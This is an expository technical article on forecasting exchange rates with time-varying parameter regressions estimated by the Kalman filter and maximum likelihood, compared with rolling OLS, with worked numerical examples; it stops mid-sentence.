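# Time-varying parameter regressions estimated by maximum likelihood for exchange-rate forecasting, compared with rolling OLS

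## Exchange-rate forecasting regressions and why their coefficients may change

A time-varying parameter (TVP) regression is a regression whose coefficients may change every period. Economists use it to forecast exchange rates because the relationship between a currency and the economic variables that should drive it appears to change from decade to decade, and sometimes from year to year. A simpler method starts from the same equation but re-estimates it as an ordinary regression on a moving window of recent data, so that old observations drop out.

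### The predictive regression

Let $S_t$ be the price of one unit of foreign currency in home currency, say dollars per euro, and let $s_t = \ln S_t$. A rise in $s_t$ is a depreciation of the home currency, and the change over $h$ periods, $s_{t+h} - s_t$, is roughly the proportional change in the exchange rate. In logs, the best forecasts of dollars per euro and euros per dollar differ only in sign, whereas the best forecasts of the unlogged rates are not generally reciprocals of each other.

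The predictive regression relates the future change to something the forecaster already knows:

$$s_{t+h} - s_t = \alpha + \beta f_t + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

Here $f_t$ is a fundamental, a macroeconomic variable such as an interest rate, inflation, money or output, usually measured as the difference between the two countries. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that minimize the sum of squared errors over the sample, and the forecast is $\hat\alpha + \hat\beta f_t$. With several fundamentals, $\beta$ and $f_t$ become vectors.

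Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, surveyed the candidates for $f_t$. Four families matter most here (an asterisk marks the foreign country):

- Interest parity: bonds in the two currencies should offer the same expected return, so the currency with the higher interest rate should depreciate by the difference. This gives $f_t = i_t - i_t^*$, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$.
- Purchasing power parity: a basket of goods should cost the same in both countries, so the gap $p_t - p_t^* - s_t$ between relative prices and the exchange rate should close over time.
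- Monetary models: relative money supplies, outputs and interest rates imply a level for the exchange rate, and the distance from that level is the predictor.
- Taylor-rule models: central banks set interest rates in response to inflation and to the output gap (output relative to its potential), so differences in these between two countries should help to predict their exchange rate.

Theory often implies a value or a sign for $\beta$, but estimates often differ from it. Rossi reports that the estimated slope on the interest differential is typically negative, whereas uncovered interest parity implies a slope of plus one. Purchasing power parity fits the data better over long periods, but deviations from it take three to five years to shrink by half, so very little of a deviation disappears in any one month.

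### How forecasters keep score

The usual benchmark is the random walk without drift, which forecasts no change in the exchange rate. It has no coefficients to estimate, and its forecast error is the change that occurs. In Rossi's survey, it was the hardest benchmark to beat.

If $e_{t+h}$ is the forecast error and the forecaster has made $P$ forecasts, the mean squared forecast error is

$$\text{MSFE} = \frac{1}{P}\sum e_{t+h}^2$$

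and its square root, the RMSFE, is in the same units as the exchange-rate change. Studies usually report the ratio of the model's RMSFE to the random walk's, where anything below one favours the model. It pays to check which ratio an author has used, since an RMSFE ratio of 0.98 is an MSFE ratio of 0.96.

These errors must come from data not used in the estimation. In-sample fit measures how well a regression explains the same observations that produced its coefficients, and adding a variable can never increase the sum of squared errors. An out-of-sample test imitates forecasting in practice. The researcher estimates the regression on data up to some date, forecasts the next $h$ periods, records the error, then moves forward one period and repeats. A variable can have a highly significant coefficient over the full sample and still be useless for forecasting out of sample, for example because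 the full-sample coefficient averages over periods in which the true coefficient was quite different.

### The result of 1983

Out-of-sample tests became standard in this field because of a result in Meese and Rogoff's *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983). They tested three structural models, which derive the exchange rate from economic theory: a monetary model with flexible prices, one with sticky prices, and a version of the sticky-price model that added trade balances. Regressions of this kind had done reasonably well in-sample. Rogoff later explained that he and Meese tested the models out of sample because in-sample tests can hide unstable parameters and misspecified models.

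Their monthly data began in March 1973, with the start of floating rates, and ended in June 1981. They estimated each model on data through November 1976, forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead, added December 1976, re-estimated, and so on. (They called these "rolling regressions", but the sample only grew. In today's terms the scheme is recursive.)

The structural models related the exchange rate to fundamentals of the same date, so a forecast for next June needed next June's money supply and interest rates. Meese and Rogoff used the values that later occurred, which a real forecaster could not have known. Errors in predicting these inputs therefore could not explain the models' poor forecasts.

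In the main comparison, covering the dollar against the mark, the pound, the yen and a trade-weighted basket, still no model had a lower RMSFE than the random walk at any horizon. A search through alternative specifications found scattered exceptions, mostly tiny. For example, with past inflation as the measure of expected inflation, two models beat the random walk for the dollar/mark rate at one month, by 0.02 and 0.05 percent. The table shows a variant in which price levels replace money supplies and incomes.

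| Exchange rate and horizon | Random walk | Purchasing power parity | Sticky prices | Sticky prices and trade balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark, 1 month | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Dollar/mark, 12 months | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen, 1 month | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Dollar/yen, 12 months | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound, 1 month | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
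| Dollar/pound, 12 months | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |

*RMSFE, approximately in percent, from Meese and Rogoff.*

For the dollar/mark rate at twelve months, the parity model's RMSFE ratio is 15.25/12.98, or about 1.17. The random walk does not forecast well either. An RMSFE of 18 percent a year ahead is very large, and the models' errors were even larger.

Poor coefficient estimates were a likely explanation for the forecast failures, since three and a half years of monthly data is a small sample. In a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) therefore imposed slopes from theory and earlier work on money demand instead of estimating them. They tried 150 combinations for the flexible-price model, 330 for the sticky-price model and 660 for the version with trade balances. None beat the random walk at horizons under twelve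 months. Some did at longer horizons, but the best combination varied with the horizon.

That largely rules out sampling error as the explanation, but changing coefficients remain a possibility because every combination in the grid kept its slopes fixed for the whole period. Meese and Rogoff listed the two oil shocks, shifts in world trade and changes in policy regime as reasons why the parameters might have moved during the seventies, and suggested the Kalman filter (the recursion that updates a TVP model's coefficients after each observation) as a remedy. The companion chapter also found that the money-demand equation underlying all three models failed tests for a stable intercept at each of four dates.

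They cautioned that unstable parameters need not explain why a random walk forecasts better, unless the parameters themselves follow a random walk. Their one attempt to allow for unstable parameters also failed. They had fitted an autoregression, which predicts the exchange rate from its own past, with weights that fell by 5 percent for each month of age, so that an observation fourteen months old counted about half as much as a new one.

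### Why the coefficients might move

Changes in economic policy are the most concrete reason for coefficients to change. Suppose US inflation is higher than expected. If traders trust the Federal Reserve to respond by raising interest rates more than one for one, the dollar should rise on the news. Without that trust, the dollar may well fall. The coefficient on inflation can therefore change sign when the central bank's behaviour changes, even if the rest of the economy stays the same.

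In *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, Engel and Wu (2025) regressed monthly changes in the dollar on real interest rates, inflation, the trade balance and measures of global risk and liquidity. From 1999 to 2023, the regression explained 25 to 30 percent of the variance in the dollar's changes against five currencies, including the euro and the pound, and 40 percent against the Canadian and Australian dollars. In 20-year samples starting from 1973, the same variables were usually insignificant and sometimes had the wrong sign. The fit improved almost steadily as the samples moved forward. Engel and Wu attribute the improvement to credible inflation targeting. In support, they show that the link between interest rates and exchange rates strengthened after each country's estimated interest-rate rule became firm enough to control inflation.

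These regressions use fundamentals from the same month as the exchange-rate change, so a good fit does not show that they forecast well. The improvement also looks smooth partly because of the method. Data from after a sudden regime change enter the 20-year sample one month at a time, which makes the change look gradual.

The other leading explanation does not require a change in policy. Bacchetta and van Wincoop (2013), in *On the unstable relationship between exchange rates and macroeconomic fundamentals*, assume that traders do not know the true coefficients and cannot see everything that moves a currency. Suppose a hidden shock lowers the dollar while the United States has a large current account deficit. Traders cannot tell whether something unseen has happened or whether deficits matter more than they had thought. A rational trader gives some credence to each explanation and from then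 on puts more weight on the deficit, which has become a "scapegoat".

This would be harmless if the exchange rate depended only on the true coefficients. In the model, though, the weight on a fundamental is mainly

$$\theta\beta + (1-\theta)E_t\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the true coefficient, $E_t\beta$ is the traders' current belief about it, and $\theta$ lies between zero and one. (A further term captures how the latest data shift the belief itself.) Currency prices depend heavily on the expected future, which makes $\theta$ small. At the values Bacchetta and van Wincoop use, it works out at about 0.24, so beliefs carry roughly three quarters of the weight. In a simulated 33-year history with five fundamentals, each with a true coefficient of exactly 5, the effect of each fundamental on the exchange rate wandered over a range of 3 to 4. Learning barely helps: traders need 145 years to halve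 their uncertainty.

Fratzscher, Rime and colleagues (2015), in *The Scapegoat Theory of Exchange Rates*, found direct evidence that attention shifts in this way. They used monthly surveys in which 40 to 60 market participants rated the importance of six variables for each of 12 exchange rates between 2000 and 2011. A variable's rating tended to rise when the variable was far from its usual level and a large hidden shock hit the currency. They measured these shocks by the balance of buying and selling orders. Adding the ratings and the order data to a regression with time-varying coefficients raised the share of variance explained to about 36 percent on average. Out of sample, the regression's RMSFE was no better than the random walk's.

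The theory suggests that coefficients can vary widely while the gain from knowing them stays small, because the fundamentals account for so little of the exchange rate to begin with. When Bacchetta and van Wincoop gave the regression the exact time-varying weights from their simulation, the adjusted $R^2$ rose only from 0.010 to 0.014. With shocks three times as large, it rose from 0.066 to 0.087. In an earlier version, *On the Unstable Relationship between Exchange Rates and Macroeconomic Fundamentals* (Bacchetta and van Wincoop, 2009), the true coefficients do drift slowly, and the instability again had very little effect on out-of-sample forecasts.

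Instability of this sort is also hard to detect, so failing to find a break is only weak evidence that the coefficients are stable. A standard test for a break at an unknown date gave an average statistic of 1.0 on the simulated data, below the 6.13 needed to reject stability. On actual data for five currencies, it gave 1.3.

A change of policy regime shifts a coefficient once and for a long time, so any method that gives more weight to recent data will eventually adjust. Scapegoat effects include swings that end within months, too fast for a regression on monthly data to follow. Both may affect the coefficients. Cheung, Wang and Westermann, in *An In-Sample Evaluation of Exchange Rate Models*, compared all 16,384 combinations of 14 explanatory variables and found that the best-fitting combination changed frequently.

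### Keeping, dropping or tracking

To see how a forecaster can handle a changing coefficient, suppose that $\beta$ falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 120 months and the forecaster has to predict month 121.

Recursive OLS weights all 120 observations equally, so its estimate will be close to the coefficient's ten-year average, about 0.5, even though the current value is 0.

Rolling OLS uses only the most recent $L$ observations. With $L = 24$ the estimate centres on 0.1, much nearer the truth, but it is also noisier because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. If the predictor has unit variance and the regression error has a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is about 1.0 with 24 months and 0.46 with 120. Under these assumptions the predictor explains just 4 percent of the variance even at $\beta = 1$, which is realistic for exchange rates.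 The recursive estimate therefore has the smaller expected squared error despite its bias.

A TVP model uses every observation and models how the coefficient changes. Each month the Kalman filter compares the forecast with the outcome and adjusts the coefficient estimate in proportion to the error, by a factor called the gain. As $\beta$ falls in the example, these adjustments tend to lower the estimate, which follows $\beta$ with some delay. Older observations gradually lose weight, at a rate that depends on the drift variance, the variance of the coefficient's one-period change. The forecaster can estimate this variance from the data by maximum likelihood, but has to choose the window length $L$ when using rolling OLS.

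Besides accuracy, the TVP model has the advantage of reducing the weight on old data gradually. A rolling estimate can jump when an extreme month leaves the window, even though nothing new has happened to the currency. However, the TVP model also requires an estimate of the drift variance from short and noisy data, and a bad estimate can harm forecasts more than a badly chosen window. Cumperayot, Gulati and Kouwenberg (2025), in *A Review of Research on the Unstable Relation Between Exchange Rates*, date the first attempts to capture changing exchange-rate relations with new statistical methods to 1987. Since then, the practical question has largely remained whether a model of the drift forecasts better and more steadily than simply discarding old data.

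## Writing down how the coefficients may move

A TVP model consists of two equations, which together make up its state-space form. The measurement equation is the predictive regression with a date on its coefficients:

$$y_{t+h} = x_t'\beta_t + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

Here $y_{t+h}$ is the percentage change in the exchange rate from $t$ to $t+h$, $x_t$ is a vector of predictors that starts with a 1 for the intercept, and the error $\varepsilon_{t+h}$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The transition equation describes how the coefficients get from one period to the next. In the general form that Rossi gives in the 2013 survey, it is

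$$\beta_t = G\beta_{t-1} + c + Av_t$$

The constant $c$ is Rossi's $K$, renamed here because $K$ usually denotes the Kalman filter's gain. The matrix $G$ controls how much of last period's value carries over. The shocks $v_t$ are independent with unit variance, and $A$ converts them into coefficient changes. These changes have covariance matrix $Q = AA'$, whose diagonal entries are the drift variances.

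Wolff, as well as Schinasi and Swamy, used this transition equation in the 1980s, but like Meese and Rogoff, they related the exchange rate to fundamentals of the same date, without the $h$-period gap used here.

The coefficient shocks must also be independent of the regression errors. Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, treat this as a basic identifying assumption. If the two could move together, a forecaster could not use the data to separate a change in a coefficient from an ordinary forecast error.

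### Random-walk, mean-reverting and constant coefficients

With $G = I$ and $c = 0$, each coefficient follows a random walk. It equals last period's value plus a shock and does not tend to return to any particular level. This is the most common choice in exchange-rate work, partly because it leaves only the drift covariance to estimate.

A mean-reverting coefficient has a long-run value $\bar\beta$ and closes part of the gap each period:

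$$\beta_t = \bar\beta + \rho(\beta_{t-1} - \bar\beta) + \text{shock}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

In the general notation, $G = \rho$ and $c = (1-\rho)\bar\beta$. One of the comparison models in *A Bayesian Dirichlet Auto-Regressive Conditional Heteroskedasticity Model for Forecasting Currency Shares* (2025) has coefficients of this type. Mean reversion is attractive where theory supplies the long-run value, such as a slope of one under interest parity. Otherwise the forecaster must estimate two more numbers per coefficient, and a short sample provides little information about either. The reversion can also be very slow. Canova (1993), in *Modelling and forecasting exchange rates with a Bayesian time-varying coefficient model*, simulated 500 observations with $\rho = 0.999$. At that rate a coefficient needs 693 periods to close half the gap to its long-run value, so in a sample of 500 it is practically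 a random walk.

The coefficients are constant when $G = I$, $c = 0$ and the drift covariance is zero. If the filter also starts with no prior information about the coefficients, its estimates are the same as those of recursive OLS.

These choices matter more at longer horizons. Suppose a forecaster in December 2025 wants to predict the exchange rate twelve months ahead. The latest complete observation pairs the predictors of December 2024 with the change over 2025, so the coefficient estimates stop at December 2024. The forecaster must carry them forward a year before multiplying them by the current predictors. Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025), in *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, do this by simulating the transition equation forward $h$ periods from the last estimate.

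The table shows the result for a slope whose latest estimate is 1.5. It assumes a monthly coefficient shock with a standard deviation of 0.1 and, for the mean-reverting case, $\bar\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.95$.

| Coefficient | Value used in the forecast | Standard deviation added by 12 months of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| Mean-reverting | 0.5 + 0.95¹² × 1.0 = 1.04 | 0.27 |
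| Constant | The full-sample estimate | 0 |

The point forecast differs by almost a third between the first two rows. At a one-month horizon the mean-reverting value would be 1.45, so the choice would hardly matter. The added uncertainty is small in every case. For a predictor one unit from zero, it is about a third of a percentage point, whereas a currency with a monthly standard deviation of 3 percent has an annual standard deviation of about 10 percent.

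### Which coefficients move, and whether they move together

Most exchange-rate studies with TVP models let every coefficient move. *Exchange Rate Predictability in a Changing World* (Byrne, Korobilis and Ribeiro, 2014) models both the intercept and the slope of a quarterly regression as random walks. *Are Exchange Rates Really Random Walks?* (Rossi, 2005) does the same for up to five coefficients in a monthly regression: the intercept and the slopes on the previous month's changes in the exchange rate, relative money, relative output and the interest differential.

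Setting a coefficient's drift variance to zero instead holds it constant while the others move. Rossi's stability tests give some reason to do this. For some currencies, the coefficients on the fundamentals were unstable, but similar tests found no instability in the coefficients on past exchange-rate changes.

The intercept needs a separate decision, because letting it move gives the currency a trend that itself changes over time. If the intercept follows a random walk, the log exchange rate must be differenced twice to become stationary, which is a strong claim about a currency. Stock and Watson discuss the same implication for US output. Unit-root tests soundly reject it there, but those tests are unreliable when the trend changes only slightly, so the rejection is not conclusive.

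The intercept and the slope can also be hard to tell apart. If the interest differential stays near 2 percent for several years, a rise of 0.2 in the intercept has about the same effect on the forecast as a rise of 0.1 in the slope. Fixing the intercept removes the ambiguity, but a true shift in the currency's trend will then show up as a spurious change in the slope.

A fixed intercept seems the better starting point for monthly exchange rates. The benchmark has no trend, and estimating one that varies over time adds noise. Some evidence from other data also supports this choice. Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, tested 76 monthly US series. The tests that respond mainly to intercept shifts seldom rejected stability, while several of the others rejected it often.

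The next choice is whether shocks to different coefficients may be correlated. A diagonal drift covariance matrix assumes they are not. With $k$ coefficients, it has $k$ drift variances, whereas a full matrix has $k(k+1)/2$ distinct elements. With five coefficients, and counting the error variance, a diagonal matrix gives 6 parameters to estimate and a full matrix gives 16. Fan and colleagues and Byrne and colleagues both use a diagonal matrix.

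A full matrix has economic appeal because a new policy regime could plausibly change the coefficients on inflation and the output gap at the same time, but the data rarely contain enough information to estimate it. Stock and Watson (1998) show that when the drift is small, researchers cannot determine the relative sizes and correlations of the coefficient shocks without imposing further restrictions, even as the sample grows.

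A diagonal matrix restricts the coefficients to have independent shocks, and the meaning of that restriction depends on how the forecaster writes the regression. Subtracting the mean $\bar f$ from a predictor leaves the slope unchanged but turns the intercept from $\alpha_t$ into $\alpha_t + \beta_t\bar f$. If $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ had independent shocks, the new intercept and the slope have correlated ones. It is therefore best to demean the predictors before assuming independence, so that the intercept refers to an average month.

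The size of the drift variance also depends on the regressor's units. Measuring the interest differential in decimals instead of percent multiplies its coefficient by 100 and its drift variance by 10,000. Stock and Watson (1994) divided each series by its standard deviation so that the same drift setting could apply to all of them, and Fan and colleagues standardized their variables to mean zero and variance one. In a forecasting exercise, the means and standard deviations have to come from the estimation sample, or the forecasts will use future information.

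### One number for the speed of drift

Scaling makes a much more economical specification possible. Let $M = E(x_tx_t')$ be the second-moment matrix of the predictors, which holds their average squares and cross-products. Rossi (2005) and Stock and Watson (1998) use the restriction

$$Q = \lambda^2\sigma^2M^{-1}$$

so that a single number, $\lambda$, determines every drift variance and every correlation.

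The inverse is there for a reason. Replace the predictors with the combinations $z_t = M^{-1/2}x_t$, which are uncorrelated with one another and have an average square of one. The coefficients on these combinations are $M^{1/2}\beta_t$, and their changes have covariance

$$M^{1/2}QM^{1/2} = \lambda^2\sigma^2I$$

Each coefficient on the rearranged predictors therefore follows its own random walk, and all of them move at the same speed.

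For uncorrelated standardized predictors, $M$ is the identity matrix and the scheme is a diagonal covariance with equal variances. If two standardized predictors have a correlation of 0.9, such as the interest rates of two closely linked countries, each coefficient has a drift standard deviation 2.3 times as large as it would have alone, and the shocks to the two coefficients have a correlation of −0.9. The difference between the coefficients then moves a lot while their sum moves little. Because the two predictors rarely diverge, a large change in that difference has only a modest effect on the forecast.

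With one predictor of unit variance, the monthly change in the coefficient has a standard deviation of $\lambda\sigma$. In other words, $\lambda$ is the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio $q$. Over $n$ months a random walk accumulates a standard deviation of $\lambda\sigma\sqrt n$. For $\sigma = 3$ percent and 300 months:

| λ | Monthly standard deviation of the coefficient change | Over 300 months | Variance of the drift's effect relative to the error variance, 1 coefficient | The same, 5 coefficients |
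|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.13 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.26 | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 3% | 15% |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.04 | 12% | 60% |

Rossi's grid also ran from 0.0025 to 0.02. An error of 3 percent a month is realistic for major currencies. In Rossi's data the random walk's RMSFE was between 3.1 and 3.6 percent for the French, German, Italian and Japanese currencies against the dollar. For the Canadian dollar it was 1.3 percent, so the same $\lambda$ implies less than half as much movement there.

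If a slope changes by 0.26 over 25 years, the forecast for a month in which the predictor is one standard deviation above its mean changes by about a quarter of a percentage point. At $\lambda = 0.02$ the difference is a full percentage point a month. If an intercept changed by that much, it would imply a trend of about 12 percent a year that did not exist at the start of the sample, which is hard to believe for most major currencies.

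One month of drift changes the forecast by an amount with variance $k\lambda^2\sigma^2$, and this variance accumulates over the sample. The last two columns are calculated from it. A value of $\lambda$ that is reasonable for one coefficient may therefore be far too large for five. With five coefficients and $\lambda = 0.02$, drift alone would account for 0.6/1.6, or 38 percent, of the variance of monthly exchange-rate changes after 300 months. The fundamentals in Bacchetta and van Wincoop's baseline simulation explained about 1 percent. A forecaster who adds coefficients can keep the total amount of drift the same by dividing $\lambda$ by $\sqrt k$.

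Even the largest value in the table implies gradual change. If the monthly standard deviation is 0.06, a policy announcement that moved a coefficient by 0.6 overnight would be a ten-standard-deviation event. The filter would spread such a break over many months. Fan and colleagues deal with this by letting the drift variance change over time, so that a coefficient can stay still for years and then move quickly.

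The definition of $\lambda$ varies between papers. In Stock and Watson (1998) it is larger by a factor of $T$, the number of observations, so 0.02 in a sample of 300 becomes 6. In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), which includes an application to exchange rates, $\lambda$ is a forgetting factor between zero and one, and a value of one means constant coefficients. A forgetting factor of 0.99 raises the variance of the coefficient estimates by about 1 percent each period before the new observation arrives. A forgetting factor also reduces the drift to one number, but the amount of drift then depends on how uncertain the current estimates are.

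### Overlapping horizons

The measurement equation assumes that the errors are independent over time. When $h$ is greater than one and the data are monthly, this is false by construction. The change from January to January and the change from February to February have eleven months in common. If $u_t$ is the unpredictable part of the exchange-rate change in month $t$, then

$$\varepsilon_{t+h} = u_{t+1} + u_{t+2} + \dots + u_{t+h}$$

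and errors $j$ months apart have a correlation of $(h-j)/h$. For twelve-month changes that is 0.92 between neighbouring months and still 0.5 at a distance of six. Twenty-five years of monthly data provide 289 overlapping annual changes, but only 25 that do not overlap.

A 10 percent fall in a single month therefore enters twelve consecutive observations. The filter treats it as twelve separate surprises in the same direction and adjusts the coefficients after each one. The distortion is worst for the intercept and for the coefficients on slow-moving predictors, such as interest differentials, because a run of similar errors is hard to distinguish from a change in these coefficients. As a result, maximum likelihood tends to overstate the drift variance.

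Overlapping observations are a less serious problem for rolling OLS than for a TVP model. They make the conventional OLS standard errors too small, but the forecaster can correct those afterwards without changing the coefficient estimates. In a TVP model, the assumption about the errors helps determine the Kalman gain, so a wrong assumption changes the coefficient estimates.

The simplest fix is to estimate the model on one-month changes, but a twelve-month forecast then also requires forecasting the predictors for the months in between. Fan and colleagues avoid this by defining $y_{t+h}$ as the change during the single month that ends $h$ months ahead. Their observations do not overlap at any horizon, though forecasting the cumulative change over a year requires adding up twelve such forecasts. Keeping only every twelfth observation also works in principle, but it leaves 25 data points.

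Byrne and colleagues instead forecast the whole change over one, four, eight or twelve quarters directly. The cleanest way to do this with maximum likelihood is to model the overlap between successive changes by adding the recent monthly shocks $u_t$ to the unobserved variables that the filter tracks. This adds no parameters because the shocks all have a weight of one.

Stock and Watson (1998) offer a more general correction for serially correlated errors, generalized least squares (GLS). They run OLS, fit an autoregression to the residuals, use it to filter both $y$ and $x$, and run the regression again. GLS is poorly suited to overlapping data. A finite autoregression can only approximate the correlation that overlap creates, and the method requires that today's error not affect future predictors. The purchasing-power-parity gap $p_t - p_t^* - s_t$ fails that condition because it contains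 the exchange rate.

### Volatility mistaken for drift

Exchange rates have calm years and turbulent ones, and a model with a constant $\sigma$ handles both badly. If the error standard deviation doubles from 3 to 6 percent, each observation contains a quarter as much information about the coefficients and should receive roughly a quarter of the weight. A constant $\sigma$ leaves the weight unchanged, so the coefficient estimates move too much in response to noise.

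The estimated drift variance may be wrong too. Canova shows that drifting coefficients by themselves make the variance of the exchange rate change over time. Given last period's coefficients, the variance in the notation used here is

$$\sigma^2 + x_t'Qx_t$$

With $\sigma$ fixed, only the second term can vary. If volatile months coincide with large values of the predictors, a larger $Q$ will raise the likelihood even though no coefficient has moved.

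In a debate among macroeconomists, Sims (2001) warned that a model with changing coefficients and constant error variances can make the coefficients appear to change when they don't, according to *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023). Cogley and Sargent's 2001 model drew such criticism, and they allowed the variances to change in their 2005 version, according to *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (2017).

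It is hard to tell how much apparent coefficient instability is really changing variance. Stock and Watson (1994) applied a test for random-walk coefficients to equations that predict each of 76 series from its own past. The test rejected stability for 20 percent of the series at the 5 percent level, but adjusting for changing variance reduced rejections to about the rate expected by chance. This drop does not rule out coefficient drift, because true drift also produces changing variance, so the adjusted test has less power to detect it. The adjustment mattered less for relationships between variables. In 5,700 equations that added a second variable as a predictor, a version of the test rejected stability in over 70 percent of cases at the 10 percent level, and in almost 60 percent after the adjustment.

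The standard repair is stochastic volatility, which gives the error variance its own transition equation:

$$\sigma_t^2 = \exp(g_t), \qquad g_t = \mu + \phi(g_{t-1} - \mu) + e_t, \qquad |\phi| < 1$$

The logarithm keeps the variance positive, and $\phi$ determines how long a period of high volatility lasts. *Sparse Bayesian State-Space and Time-Varying Parameter Models* (2022) recommends this form to guard against spurious drift. Fan and colleagues use it for their exchange-rate regressions and for the random walk benchmark, so that changing volatility does not put the benchmark at a disadvantage.

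Stochastic volatility makes estimation harder because $g_t$ enters through an exponential, so the Kalman filter no longer gives the exact likelihood. Researchers usually turn to Bayesian simulation instead. A forecaster who wants to keep maximum likelihood can estimate $\sigma_t$ beforehand, for example from a weighted average of recent squared residuals, and treat it as known in the filter. This form of GLS corrects the weights on calm and turbulent months, but the residuals from the preliminary regression still contain any coefficient drift that the regression left out. The drift covariance should keep a fixed average $\sigma^2$. Otherwise the coefficients will automatically move faster whenever the currency becomes volatile, which brings back the original problem.

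The opposite mistake is also possible. *Measuring Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (2020) points out that structural change may appear as volatility in a model with stochastic volatility but fixed coefficients, exaggerating how much the variance moves. Estimating the TVP model twice, once with a constant error variance and once with a changing one, is therefore worthwhile. If the drift variance falls sharply once $\sigma_t$ can move, the evidence for changing coefficients was weak.

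## Estimating the model with the Kalman filter and maximum likelihood

The Kalman filter can calculate the coefficient estimates directly from the data if the error variance and the drift variances are known. In practice they are unknown, so the forecaster runs the filter many times with different variances and keeps the ones that make the observed exchange-rate changes most probable.

### One month of filtering

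Let $y_t$ now be the exchange-rate change to be forecast from the predictors $x_t$, which the forecaster observes before the change happens. The coefficients follow random walks whose monthly changes have covariance matrix $Q$, and the regression error has variance $\sigma^2$. Each month, the filter updates an estimate $b$ of the coefficients and its covariance matrix $P$. The subscript $t|t-1$ marks values for month $t$ based on data through month $t-1$, while $t|t$ marks values that also use data from month $t$.

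Proietti and Luati (2012), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of time series models*, give the recursions for a general state-space model. For random-walk coefficients they reduce to five steps:

1. Predict the coefficients: $b_{t|t-1} = b_{t-1|t-1}$ and $P_{t|t-1} = P_{t-1|t-1} + Q$. A random walk has no preferred direction, so the estimate stays the same, but another month of drift makes it less certain.
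2. Compute the surprise, which is the one-step forecast error: $e_t = y_t - x_t'b_{t|t-1}$.
3. Compute the variance of the surprise: $F_t = x_t'P_{t|t-1}x_t + \sigma^2$. The first term comes from uncertainty about the coefficients and the second from the regression error.
4. Compute the gain: $K_t = P_{t|t-1}x_t / F_t$.
5. Update: $b_{t|t} = b_{t|t-1} + K_te_t$ and $P_{t|t} = P_{t|t-1} - K_tx_t'P_{t|t-1}$.

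With a general transition equation, only the first step changes. The prediction becomes $Gb_{t-1|t-1} + c$, with covariance $GP_{t-1|t-1}G' + Q$.

The gain is large when the coefficients are uncertain relative to the noise in the exchange rate, which is rare for currencies. The gain also depends on the predictor, because a month provides more information about a slope the further the predictor is from zero, and no direct information when the predictor is at zero. If an observation is missing, the filter skips steps 2 to 5 for that month, and $P$ grows by $Q$.

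The formulas for $P$ do not include the surprises. For given variances and predictors, the filter's estimate of uncertainty is therefore the same after a year of bad forecasts as after a year of good ones. Bad forecasts affect it only when the forecaster re-estimates the variances.

### Three months by hand

Suppose the model has one coefficient, with $\sigma^2 = 4$ and a drift variance of 0.04. Before seeing any data, the forecaster estimates the first month's coefficient at 0 with a variance of 1. The predictor takes the values 1, −1 and 2, and the exchange-rate changes are 2, 0 and 3 percent.

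| Month | Predicted coefficient | Its variance | Surprise | Surprise variance | Gain | Updated coefficient | Its variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.840 | 0.400 | 4.840 | −0.174 | 0.331 | 0.694 |
| 3 | 0.331 | 0.734 | 2.339 | 6.937 | 0.212 | 0.826 | 0.423 |

In month 2 the forecast is $-1 \times 0.4 = -0.4$ and the outcome is 0, so the surprise is positive. But the coefficient falls, because the predictor was negative and a smaller coefficient would have given a better forecast.

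The starting variance applies to month 1, so the filter adds drift only from month 2 onwards. Some programs place the starting values one period earlier. They would begin with a variance of 1.04, and the first updated coefficient would be 0.41. The difference is trivial, but it can confuse people comparing results from two programs.

### From surprises to a likelihood

The probability density of the whole sample is the density of the first observation, times the density of the second given the first, and so on. If the errors are normal, each of these conditional densities is normal too, with mean $x_t'b_{t|t-1}$ and variance $F_t$. The log-likelihood is therefore a sum over the one-step surprises:

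$$\ell = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\ln 2\pi + \ln F_t + \frac{e_t^2}{F_t}\right)$$

The drift variance affects the last two terms in opposite directions. More drift raises $F_t$, which lowers the likelihood because the model spreads its probability over a wider range of outcomes. But a larger $F_t$ also reduces the penalty for a surprise of a given size, and a coefficient that adapts faster may produce smaller surprises. The estimated drift variance is positive only if these gains exceed the loss from the wider range.

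The three months contribute −2.12, −1.72 and −2.28, which add up to about −6.13. The table compares this with two other drift variances.

| Drift variance | Final coefficient | Sum of ln F | Sum of e²/F | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5.075 | 1.650 | −6.12 |
| 0.04 | 0.83 | 5.123 | 1.622 | −6.13 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 5.930 | 1.290 | −6.37 |

A constant coefficient makes these data only 1 percent more probable than a drift variance of 0.04 does, too small a difference to favor either. A drift variance of 1, which would let the coefficient move by one unit in a typical month, makes the data only 22 percent less probable than a constant coefficient does. Yet the final coefficient ranges from 0.80 to 1.12 across these three cases. A few observations can therefore leave the drift variance almost undetermined even though the forecast depends on it. This example is only meant to illustrate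 the mechanism, since three observations are too few to estimate a drift variance in practice.

The same likelihood follows from treating the whole sample as one multivariate normal vector, as *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* does. In the example, the vector has mean zero and covariance matrix

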